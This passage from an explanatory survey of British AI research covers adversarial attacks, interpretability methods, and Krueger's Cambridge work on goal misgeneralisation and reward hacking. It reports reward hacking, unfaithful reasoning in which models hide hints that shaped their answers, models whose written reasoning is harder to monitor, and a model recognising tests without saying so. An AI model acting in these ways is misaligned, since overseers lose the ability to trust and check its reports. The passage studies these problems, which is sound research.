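Attacks usually worked less well when the attacker knew less about the model. In one test, sponge examples raised energy use 41-fold on the translation model they were designed for, but only 1.8- to 2.8-fold on three others. Poisoned digits made for a simple classifier had no effect on the convolutional network. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) cites similar evidence that altered images transfer less well between networks that label every pixel than between ordinary image classifiers. Disguised text was an exception. When Boucher and colleagues let the attacker see only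 the Facebook model's final answers, and not its probabilities, the best success rate fell from 80.0% to 79.6%.

Knowledge can also defeat a defence. Arnab and colleagues found that resizing or otherwise transforming an image made an attack much less effective, but most of the benefit disappeared when the attacker knew about the transformation and allowed for it. A defence tested only against an attacker who doesn't know about it may therefore look much better than it is. (A formal proof of robustness avoids this problem, because it covers every change within its limits.)

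The data-ordering attack requires no prior knowledge, but the attacker needs an unusual amount of control. Somebody who can alter a company's data-loading software could probably sabotage training in simpler ways, so the attack's main advantage is that inspecting the dataset would reveal nothing wrong.

### Questions written to beat a model

*Beat the AI* (2020), by Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues at UCL, used attacks to produce better training data. Paid workers read a passage and wrote a question whose answer was a phrase in it. A model then tried to answer, and the researchers kept only the questions it got wrong. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, starting with the older and weaker BiDAF, then BERT, then RoBERTa. The workers succeeded on 59% of attempts against BiDAF, 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa. AI developers now also pay people to look for weaknesses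 in their models.

Bartolo and colleagues then trained fresh copies of the models on 10,000 questions at a time. These are RoBERTa's scores for how closely its answers matched the human ones, out of 100. SQuAD and NaturalQuestions are standard collections that people wrote without an opposing model, while the writers of DROP worked against BiDAF:

| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | DROP | NaturalQuestions |
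|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

With ordinary training, the score fell from 82.8 to 22.1 as the questions were written to defeat stronger models. Training on these adversarial questions recovered part of the loss, and questions written against the weak BiDAF model helped RoBERTa almost as much as questions written against RoBERTa itself. The gains carried over to DROP, but DROP is a less independent test because its questions were written against one of the same models. On NaturalQuestions, which is more independent, the score improved by about four points at most.

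Models scored lower on SQuAD when their training questions had been written against a stronger model. Adding the full SQuAD training set of about 88,000 questions removed this drop and kept the gains from the harder questions. When trained on all the data combined, RoBERTa scored 52.7 on the questions written against it, while non-expert humans scored 73.7.

Part of the difficulty was specific to the model that the workers faced. When the researchers retrained BERT on the same data from a different random start, it correctly answered about 19% of the questions that the original had got completely wrong. They suggest having workers write questions against several models at once, so that the questions don't just exploit the quirks of one.

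## How far did British groups get in explaining what models do?

Researchers who try to explain a neural network may want to know which parts of an input led to a particular answer, such as which pixels of a scan made a network report a tumour. They may instead want to know what calculation the network performed, much as a programmer might reconstruct a program from its machine code. British groups before 2023 worked mostly on explaining particular answers, starting with images.

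### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described a simple way to make one at Oxford's Visual Geometry Group:

1. Run an image through the network and choose a class $c$, such as "dog".
2. Take the score $S_c$ that the last layer gives to that class.
3. Calculate the gradient of the score for each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel got slightly brighter. Training uses the same calculation to find out how to change the weights.
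4. Ignore the sign, keep the largest of the pixel's three colour values, and draw the results as a picture.

If $I_{ijk}$ is the brightness of colour $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, the map is

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

Making a saliency map takes one backward pass through the network, and nobody has to mark where the objects are. Simonyan and his colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, trained on hand-drawn boxes, had 29.9%, but their own 2012 entry, also trained on boxes, had 50.0%. So the maps were good at finding objects, but this is weaker evidence that they show what the network relied on, since a map could outline a dog that the network had recognised by its lead.

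To see how the method works and where it goes wrong, suppose a model computes a score for "dog" from three pixel values, $S = 3x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3$, and answers "dog" whenever the score is above zero.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Brightness in this image | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Saliency (size of the gradient) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution (weight × brightness) | 0.3 | −0.5 | 2 |

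The score is 1.8, so the answer is "dog". The saliency map ranks pixel 1 first, although that pixel is almost black and adds only 0.3 to the score, while pixel 3 adds 2. The map would also be the same for every other image, because the gradient of a linear model is just its weights. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), at the same university, made this objection in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. Deep networks are not linear, so their maps differ between images. Fong and Vedaldi thought that this reduced the problem without removing it, and that the remaining problem could explain why saliency maps often highlight irrelevant parts of a picture.

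### Do the maps depend on the model?

By 2018 researchers had published many variants that gave cleaner pictures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), mostly at Google, tested whether the pictures depended on the trained network. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back, and drew the maps again. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal when its weights are randomised.

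| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The Oxford method of 2013 | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided BackProp | Discards negative gradients on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided BackProp | Failed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply gradients by the image's own values | Mixed |

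The three-pixel model shows why the last group got a mixed result. If the random weights are −2, 1 and 3, the contributions become −0.2, 0.5 and 3. Two signs have flipped, but the order of the pixels by size of contribution is unchanged because the bright pixel still dominates. In the real tests, the outline of a bird remained visible even after the learned weights in many layers had been replaced with random ones.

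In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed again, while Guided BackProp still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without a model. They also credited a 2016 paper by Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi at Oxford, which had found that some of these methods gave much the same map whichever neuron they were supposed to explain.

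*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the tests' results depend on the images used. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, both the plain gradient and Guided BackProp passed, so this result gave no reason to prefer either. A method can also pass and still rank the pixels wrongly. In the three-pixel model, the plain gradient passes because new weights give a new map, but it puts the wrong pixel first.

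### Deleting part of the picture

Fong and Vedaldi's alternative was to change the image and see what happened to the answer. Their method looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. A mask $m$ has a value of 1 where the image stays as it is and 0 where the program blurs it away, and the program searches for

$$m^* = \arg\min_m\; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(x_m)$$

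The first term measures how much of the image is removed, and $f_c(x_m)$ is the score of the blurred image. In the three-pixel model, setting pixel 1 to zero leaves a score of 1.5, and setting pixel 2 to zero raises the score to 2.3. Setting pixel 3 to zero lowers the score to −0.2 and changes the answer, so the method picks pixel 3.

Anyone can check an explanation that highlights part of an image by deleting that part and seeing whether the network's score falls. Another method had highlighted a truck's back bumper as evidence for "truck", but when Fong and Vedaldi blurred the bumper, the score rose from 0.717 to 0.850. In an image of a plate of chocolate sauce, their own method highlighted the spoon as evidence for "chocolate sauce".

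Because the search looks for small changes with a large effect, it tends to find adversarial examples, the subject of the previous section. In one case the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it put sharp patterns in the sky and left the object alone. Fong and Vedaldi discouraged this by requiring smooth masks and shifting them slightly at random, but the result then depended on how heavily they weighted smoothness against size. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removed that choice by fixing the mask's area in advance and finding the best mask of that size. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping only the best 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole picture.

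### Pictures made from the network

Saliency maps and deletion both explain a single answer. Two other Oxford methods create new images in order to show what a network has stored. Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image that maximises a class score, with a penalty on extreme pixel values:

$$\arg\max_I\; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

In the three-pixel model, the solution is the weights divided by $2\lambda$, so the picture shows the weights, rescaled. A deep network has no such formula, so the program starts from a blank image and improves it step by step. The resulting pictures were ghostly and combined several views of an object. The optimisation method came from a 2009 report by researchers in Montreal, and the Oxford group's contribution was to apply it to a large classifier trained on ImageNet.

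Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, asked how much of a photograph survives at each layer. They recorded the neuron values $\Phi(x_0)$ that a photograph $x_0$ produced at some layer, threw the photograph away, and searched from random noise for an image that produced the same values:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x\; \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

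The term $R$ penalises images that look unlike photographs, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply. This method, called feature inversion, recovered recognisable pictures from every convolutional layer, though they got fuzzier with depth. Pictures recovered from the last few layers were rearranged. For example, a photograph of a flamingo produced several flamingos, or parts of them, in different places and sizes, which suggests that the network had retained information about the parts but lost information about their positions.

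The reconstructions looked least like the original at the last layer, yet the error there, measured in neuron values, was only 8.5%, because very different images can produce nearly the same values at that layer. When Mahendran and Vedaldi relaxed the penalty $R$, they matched the values even better with images that barely resembled photographs. The natural look of the reconstructions therefore comes partly from $R$, so they aren't a direct view of what the network represents.

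### Attention heads in a translation model

The transformers behind language models process text with components called attention heads. For each word, a head gives every word in the sentence a weight and collects information in proportion to those weights. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied the heads in a translation model. The work was only partly British, since Ivan Titov and Rico Sennrich were at Edinburgh but Elena Voita was at the Russian company Yandex and the University of Amsterdam.

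The part of the model that reads the source sentence had 48 attention heads, and the researchers could name the roles of the most important ones. Some attended to the next or previous word at least 90% of the time. Others tracked grammatical relations, and one of these found a verb's object correctly 78% of the time, compared with 41% for a guess based on the object's usual position. A head in the first layer picked out the rarest words in the sentence.

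To find out whether the other heads mattered, the team multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ and trained the model further with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

Raising $\lambda$ closes more gates. On the harder of two English–Russian datasets, the team removed 38 of the 48 heads, and BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations, fell by 0.15 points from about 30. On the other dataset, film subtitles, they kept only four heads and lost 0.25 points. The heads with recognisable roles were the last to be removed.

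The experiment shows that a model can learn to work without most of its heads, but it doesn't show that the 38 heads did nothing before they were removed. The rest of the reading half of the model kept training while the gates closed, and the team saw functions move between heads. Some heads that had tracked neighbouring words, for example, started to track grammar as well. Small models trained from scratch with the same few heads did worse than the pruned ones, so the extra heads were apparently useful during training.

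### Explanations in words

In 2018, Oana-Maria Camburu at Oxford and colleagues including Tim Rocktäschel of UCL tried to get a model to explain its answers in English. The model had to decide whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers paid people to write a reason for each answer in an existing collection of some 570,000 sentence pairs, and called the extended dataset e-SNLI. They then trained networks on it to produce reasons as well as answers.

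One version chose its answer and then wrote an explanation. It was right about 84% of the time, but the researchers accepted only about 35% of a sample of explanations for its correct answers. Another version wrote the explanation first, and a separate network chose the answer from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to about 82%, while the share of acceptable explanations rose to about 64%. The second design also guarantees that the answer depends on the explanation, but it doesn't show how the first network arrived at the explanation.

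Two years later, Camburu and a partly different team tried to make such a model contradict itself. They trained a second network to work backwards from an explanation to an input likely to produce it. They then took one of the original model's explanations, wrote statements that contradicted it, used the second network to generate inputs likely to produce those statements, and ran the original model on them. For about one test example in twenty, the model gave two explanations that could not both be true, such as one that relied on there being a dog in a picture and another that relied on there being no dog in it.

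When a model gives contradictory explanations, they may misdescribe how it reached its answers, or they may accurately describe an inconsistent process. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities. Consistent explanations aren't necessarily accurate either, since a model could give the same false explanation every time.

### Concepts, and who used the explanations

Researchers at Cambridge, including Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, Mateja Jamnik and Adrian Weller, built the explanation into the network's design. Their concept embedding models (2022) extend an American idea, the concept bottleneck, in which a network first estimates concepts that people have named, such as whether a bird has a yellow belly, and then identifies the species from those estimates. With one number per concept, accuracy suffers if the list of concepts is incomplete. The Cambridge model learns two lists of numbers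 for each concept, $c^+$ for when it is present and $c^-$ for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the estimated probability $p$:

$$c = p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-$$

If the model misses the yellow belly, an expert can set $p$ to 1 and the species prediction updates. During training, the program makes such corrections at random so that the model learns to respond to them. The longer lists recover accuracy because they carry more information, but the extra information stored under the yellow-belly label can be unrelated to yellow bellies. Another Cambridge group, again including Jamnik and Weller, had already found in 2021 that ordinary concept bottlenecks often based a concept on unrelated parts of the image. They showed this with saliency maps, so some of the doubts about those maps also apply to their result.

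In a 2020 study, Umang Bhatt, Weller and others interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations to find out how they used explanations. The engineers who had built the model received most of the explanations and used them to find faults. The people affected by the model's decisions seldom saw any, although the standard argument for this research is that people such as rejected loan applicants need explanations. Starting with engineers may be reasonable, because they can test a doubtful explanation against the model, which an applicant can't do.

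### From answers to mechanisms

Fong and Vedaldi distinguished what a network does from how it does it, and said that they focused mainly on the "what". Reverse-engineering the "how" became a separate field, mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the parts inside a network and show how they combine to produce its behaviour.

*Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article by Chris Olah and two colleagues at Google, cited two Oxford methods, class-maximising images and feature inversion, and used the same kind of optimisation to draw what individual neurons respond to. Olah's later work on circuits, small groups of connected neurons with an identifiable function, relied heavily on such pictures. Oxford research moved in this direction in 2019, when Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (who was by then at Facebook) applied their masks to channels inside the network and used feature inversion to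 show what the important channels contained.

The translation study resembles the new field more closely, because it identified components, gave them roles and tested those roles by removing parts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an influential Anthropic paper about attention heads that continue repeated patterns in text, cites the study. But a citation is modest evidence of influence, and the Anthropic researchers had their own mathematical account of how heads work together.

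Before 2023, British departments had no sustained programme of reverse-engineering language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which set out the field's agenda, has a long list of authors from companies, nonprofits and American universities. One of them, Nandi Schoots, was at King's College London and Imperial. Six were at Apollo Research, a safety organisation founded in London, so the British part of the list came mostly from outside universities.

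### Interpretability in 2026

The companies that did most to build mechanistic interpretability have since lowered their ambitions for it. Google DeepMind's team moved from complete reverse-engineering to problems with more immediate uses, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team followed a year later, giving priority to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

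Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field gave up on single neurons too early. He blames design faults in the image network that convinced researchers that neurons mix unrelated concepts. With ordinary improvements to the design, he finds that at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used selected neurons in language models to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

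Researchers are also using gradients again. Anthropic's Jacobian lens averages gradients over many positions in a text to read out the concepts a language model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding groups of positions whose gradients were too noisy. Its mathematics is related to that of the saliency map, but they don't describe the lens as descended from it.

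Camburu's question, whether a model's explanation matches its real reasons, matters more now that language models write out their reasoning before they answer and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may be harder to monitor this way. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

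One response is to translate the network's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's neuron values in ordinary text, and a second to rebuild the values from the description. A description counts as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction, so the method is distantly related to feature inversion. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test, though this did not appear in its output. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent description could still be wrong, as Camburu's were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

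## What did David Krueger's Cambridge lab find?

David Krueger's group at Cambridge studied how AI agents can learn to pursue the wrong thing and become very good at it. Its two best-known papers, both from 2022, cover agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward and agents that score well on an incorrect reward.

### The lab and its money

Krueger earned his doctorate in Montreal and was an assistant professor at Cambridge from June 2021 to September 2024. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (Trazzi, 2023) quotes him as calling "agenda" a "very grandiose term". His approach was to hire people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem, put them together and "just see what happens". His seven doctoral students largely chose their own research.

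Krueger told Trazzi that he did not expect technical work to make alignment reliable enough to remove the risk of extinction, so people would have to be able to agree not to build or release some systems. In his Future of Life Institute profile, he says technical research is unlikely to play a decisive part.

Donors worried about advanced AI supported the lab from the start. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report lists up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended $250,000 over four years and later recommended $140,050 for a charity in Berkeley to collaborate with Krueger.

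The three early grants total $1.45 million, but the lab may have received less because the first $120,000 of anything the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Krueger was to go to the Long-Term Future Fund. If Tallinn's $1 million includes that repayment, the lab received $1.33 million from the three grants.

Adam Gleave, who assessed the application for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought that only one university lab in the world, at Berkeley, had a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety. Many students who cared about the subject ended up in labs that worked on something else. Gleave estimated that training in a safety lab would save each of them six months to a year of catching up after graduation. There were also practical reasons for funding, as Krueger got his job offer after many scholarship deadlines had passed and the lab he was joining was short of GPUs.

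Krueger spent a little over three years at Cambridge. He has since returned to Montreal, where he is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, according to Mila's *David Scott Krueger* page.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent that kept going to the corner of a maze after the cheese had moved. The project began outside Krueger's lab, with a team brought together by the AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms temporary research groups. Krueger joined after the team had posted a first version. He suggested the formal definition and one of the maze experiments, and did much of the writing. Lauro Langosco, one of the three lead authors, was his doctoral student. Lee Sharkey was at Tübingen and Jacob Pfau at Edinburgh. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind ran one experiment after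 the conference's deadline for adding authors, so his name is only on the later version.

When an agent trained to maximise a reward $R$ is moved to an environment unlike the one it trained in, its capabilities may fail to generalise, and it may start bumping into walls, for example. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent still acts capably but collects little reward, because it behaves as if it were maximising a different reward $R'$. Langosco and colleagues call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous than incompetence, which causes only accidents, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad results.

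Goal misgeneralization requires two conditions, both of them common. The training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in a new environment, and some proxy must be correlated with the reward in training but not in the new environment. Langosco and colleagues compare the result to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

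They tested the idea on Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. Each agent normally trained on 100,000 levels and then played a modified version of the game:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere the agent could reach | Ran to the end, mostly ignoring the coin |
| Maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
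| Maze with two objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the trained agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin still had some effect on its behavior. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably.

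In Krueger's maze experiment, the cheese's position varied only within a region around the top right corner, which the researchers enlarged step by step. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent that heads for the corner still gets rewarded when the cheese is always nearby, whereas running to the end often earns no reward when the coin is in a completely random place.

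The test with two objects had no correct answer, because the training reward did not distinguish between seeking yellow and seeking lines. The agent's preference for yellow counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted it to seek lines. The 89% figure comes from 102 trials and excludes those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It shows that the agent strongly preferred colour to shape, which an engineer could not have known from the training results alone.

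Keys were scarce during training, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In the test, half the keys were useless. The game displays pictures of collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach those pictures.

### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

The researchers inferred each goal from the agent's behaviour, but several goals can fit the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might have learned to run right or to run to the end wall. To find out which, they made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

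This result describes only the actor, the part of the trained system that chooses moves. The other part, the critic, estimates future reward. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images it was about the same whether or not a coin was visible. So instead of learning about the coin, the actor had learned to run right and the critic had learned to value the wall. Langosco and colleagues also drew saliency maps with the Oxford method of 2013. The maps highlighted the wall at least as strongly as the coin but could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

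The formal definition tries to make "acting towards a goal" measurable. It compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. Under the first, the agent is pursuing some reward $R$. Under the second, it is a "device" $d$ that responds to what is in front of it according to fixed rules. Each explanation gets a probability, averaged over all the rewards or devices that the researcher considers possible:

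$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

Orseau tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led efficiently to the goal's old position, the goal-seeking explanation was millions of times more probable than the other. When a path wandered at random until it reached a memorised route, the probability that a goal-seeking agent had produced it was 7%. The definition separated the two kinds of failure, but the researchers had written the paths themselves to imitate each kind. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, and that it is hard to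 choose sensible starting probabilities for the possible goals.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the distinction between goals and capabilities as a sensible way to describe behaviour, but finds that the two overlap in agents that set their own targets. Estimating whether a target is reachable is a capability, but the estimate also affects which target the agent pursues, so one wrong estimate can cause both goal and capability failures.

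All four games are toy environments, and the researchers deliberately set up the correlations that misled the agents. The experiments show that a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal, but not how often this problem would arise in a large system trained on varied data.

### Searching for the levels that matter

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that having 2% of training levels separate the intended goal from the proxy is often not enough. They built three small grid worlds in which they could control that share. In two of them, a maze with cheese in the corner and a version of keys and chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually had the cheese on it, 1% was enough. The 2% in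 CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and Langosco and colleagues had not tried smaller shares above zero.

Ordinary training fails here because it maximises the average score. Suppose each level is worth at most one point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, and training may stop before correcting such a small loss. In the levels with the cheese elsewhere, though, the agent can lose the whole point. The shortfall from the best possible score in a level is called regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose making the worst regret as small as possible:

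$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \left[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing moves), $\theta$ is a level, and $V$ is the expected score. In practice, a second program searches for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy that is nearly optimal on this measure will also get a nearly optimal score in use, provided the program can choose from every level the agent might later face.

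Their most advanced method edits training levels as well as selecting them. When regret could be calculated exactly, agents trained with this method learned the right goal in all three worlds, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished it from the wrong one. But calculating exact regret requires solving each level in advance, which is rarely possible outside toy environments. When regret was estimated from the agent's best score so far, the method did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests world. High scores are rare in levels with few chests, so the best score did not show how much the agent could improve.

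The approach also relies on the reward being correct in the rare levels, where a designer is most likely to have overlooked something. The paper is not an independent check on the lab's earlier work, because Krueger is a co-author and, according to the ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* page, Karim Abdel Sadek was an intern at Krueger's lab during the project.

Another possible remedy is to retrain a model that has learned to rely on a misleading cue. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, which Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Krueger and others posted in November 2022, showed that ordinary further training could fail to remove that reliance in image classifiers. The team compared two networks by moving gradually in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's. If the error rises sharply on the way, the two networks probably work differently. The team used this idea to design a kind of retraining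 that pushes a network away from its old method. Lubana was based in the United States, so the lab can claim only part of the credit.

### When is a proxy reward safe?

In goal misgeneralisation, the agent scores badly on a reward that may be correct, whereas in reward hacking it scores well on a faulty one. In a well-known example of reward hacking, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. Joar Skalse was at Oxford, Nikolaus Howe was at Mila in Montreal, and Krueger and his student Dmitrii Krasheninnikov were at Cambridge.

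Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy, meaning the total reward it can expect by the designer's real standard, and $J_2(\pi)$ its return on the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, there is some change of policy that improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. Consider three policies and two possible proxies:

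| Policy | True return | Proxy X | Proxy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C with probability 0.75, otherwise A | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Proxy X is hackable, because switching from C to B raises the proxy from 2 to 3 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2. Proxy Y looks safe if A, B and C are the only choices. It gives B and C the same value, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

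The last row shows that proxy Y is hackable after all. An agent that picks C three times out of four, and otherwise A, has a true return of 2.5 and scores 1.75 on proxy Y. Switching to B raises the proxy score to 2 but lowers the true return to 2.

The same trick works against almost any proxy. If $p$ is the probability of choosing C, the mixture's true return is $1 + 2p$ and its return on proxy Y is $1 + p$. Policy B has the same true return as the mixture at $p = 0.5$ but the same proxy return at $p = 1$, so any mixture between those values has a higher true return than B and a lower proxy return. The only way to prevent this is to give B a proxy return of 1.5. The proxy returns are then 1, 1.5 and 2, which are the true returns on a different scale. A designer who could write down that proxy would already know the true reward well enough to use it. The only other safe proxy gives every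 policy the same return, so the agent can't learn anything from it.

This argument needs an agent that makes a random choice at the start and remembers it. Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for agents without memory, using the fact that a return is a sum over situations $s$ and actions $a$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $F^\pi(s,a)$ counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later visits counting for less. Small changes to a policy's probabilities can shift these counts in many directions. Unless the two rewards always rise and fall together, one of those shifts raises the proxy and lowers the true return. This remains true even if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

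### Finite choices and a correction

A second theorem is more encouraging. It holds that if an agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always a proxy that is safe, informative and different from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate how fragile such proxies can be with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen:

| True value of each room | Proxy value of each room | Safe? | Example of a reversal |
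|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No | Attic beats bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Attic and bedroom beat kitchen |

Leaving out one room is harmless in the first case, but leaving out two makes the robot prefer one clean room to two. In the last row, the proxy fails only because the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, a difference that someone instructing a cleaning robot could easily miss.

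*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, corrected the second theorem. The original version required only two policies with different visit counts. But with exactly two policies, a proxy either ranks them correctly, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, reverses them, which makes it hackable, or ranks them equally, which makes it uninformative, so the promised proxy does not exist. The same problem arises with more policies if all their visit counts lie on one straight line. The corrected theorem excludes this case, which the researchers consider minor and easy to avoid.

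They also proved the first theorem again by a more general method, which covers agents that plan with an imperfect model of how the world responds. Such a model will almost always rank some pair of policies wrongly, and limiting the agent to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees that this can be avoided. For these agents they calculated how far ahead it is safe to plan. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the model's probabilities are off by at most one percentage point, and the designer can accept wrong rankings with gaps of up to 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. An agent that multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay has an effective horizon of 10, which is within the limit. With a factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100, so the guarantee no longer applies.

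### A less strict definition

Skalse and colleagues called their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts any reversal in how the proxy and the true reward rank policies, however small and however unlikely an agent is to find it. In their example, a robot is learning to wash dishes, and one of its possible policies solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty. The true reward ranks that policy higher and the dishwashing proxy ranks it lower, so the pair is hackable, but this isn't a practical concern because the robot would never have found that policy. Calling a proxy hackable means that hacking is possible, which is true of most useful proxies.

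Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, objected that a safe proxy under this definition has to be the true reward on a different scale, which is too much to ask. That is fair for policies with random choices, which is what neural networks usually learn, though it overlooks the theorem about finite lists. The three Berkeley researchers start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They require a proxy $\tilde R$ to be correlated with the true reward $R$ in the situations that the base policy encounters:

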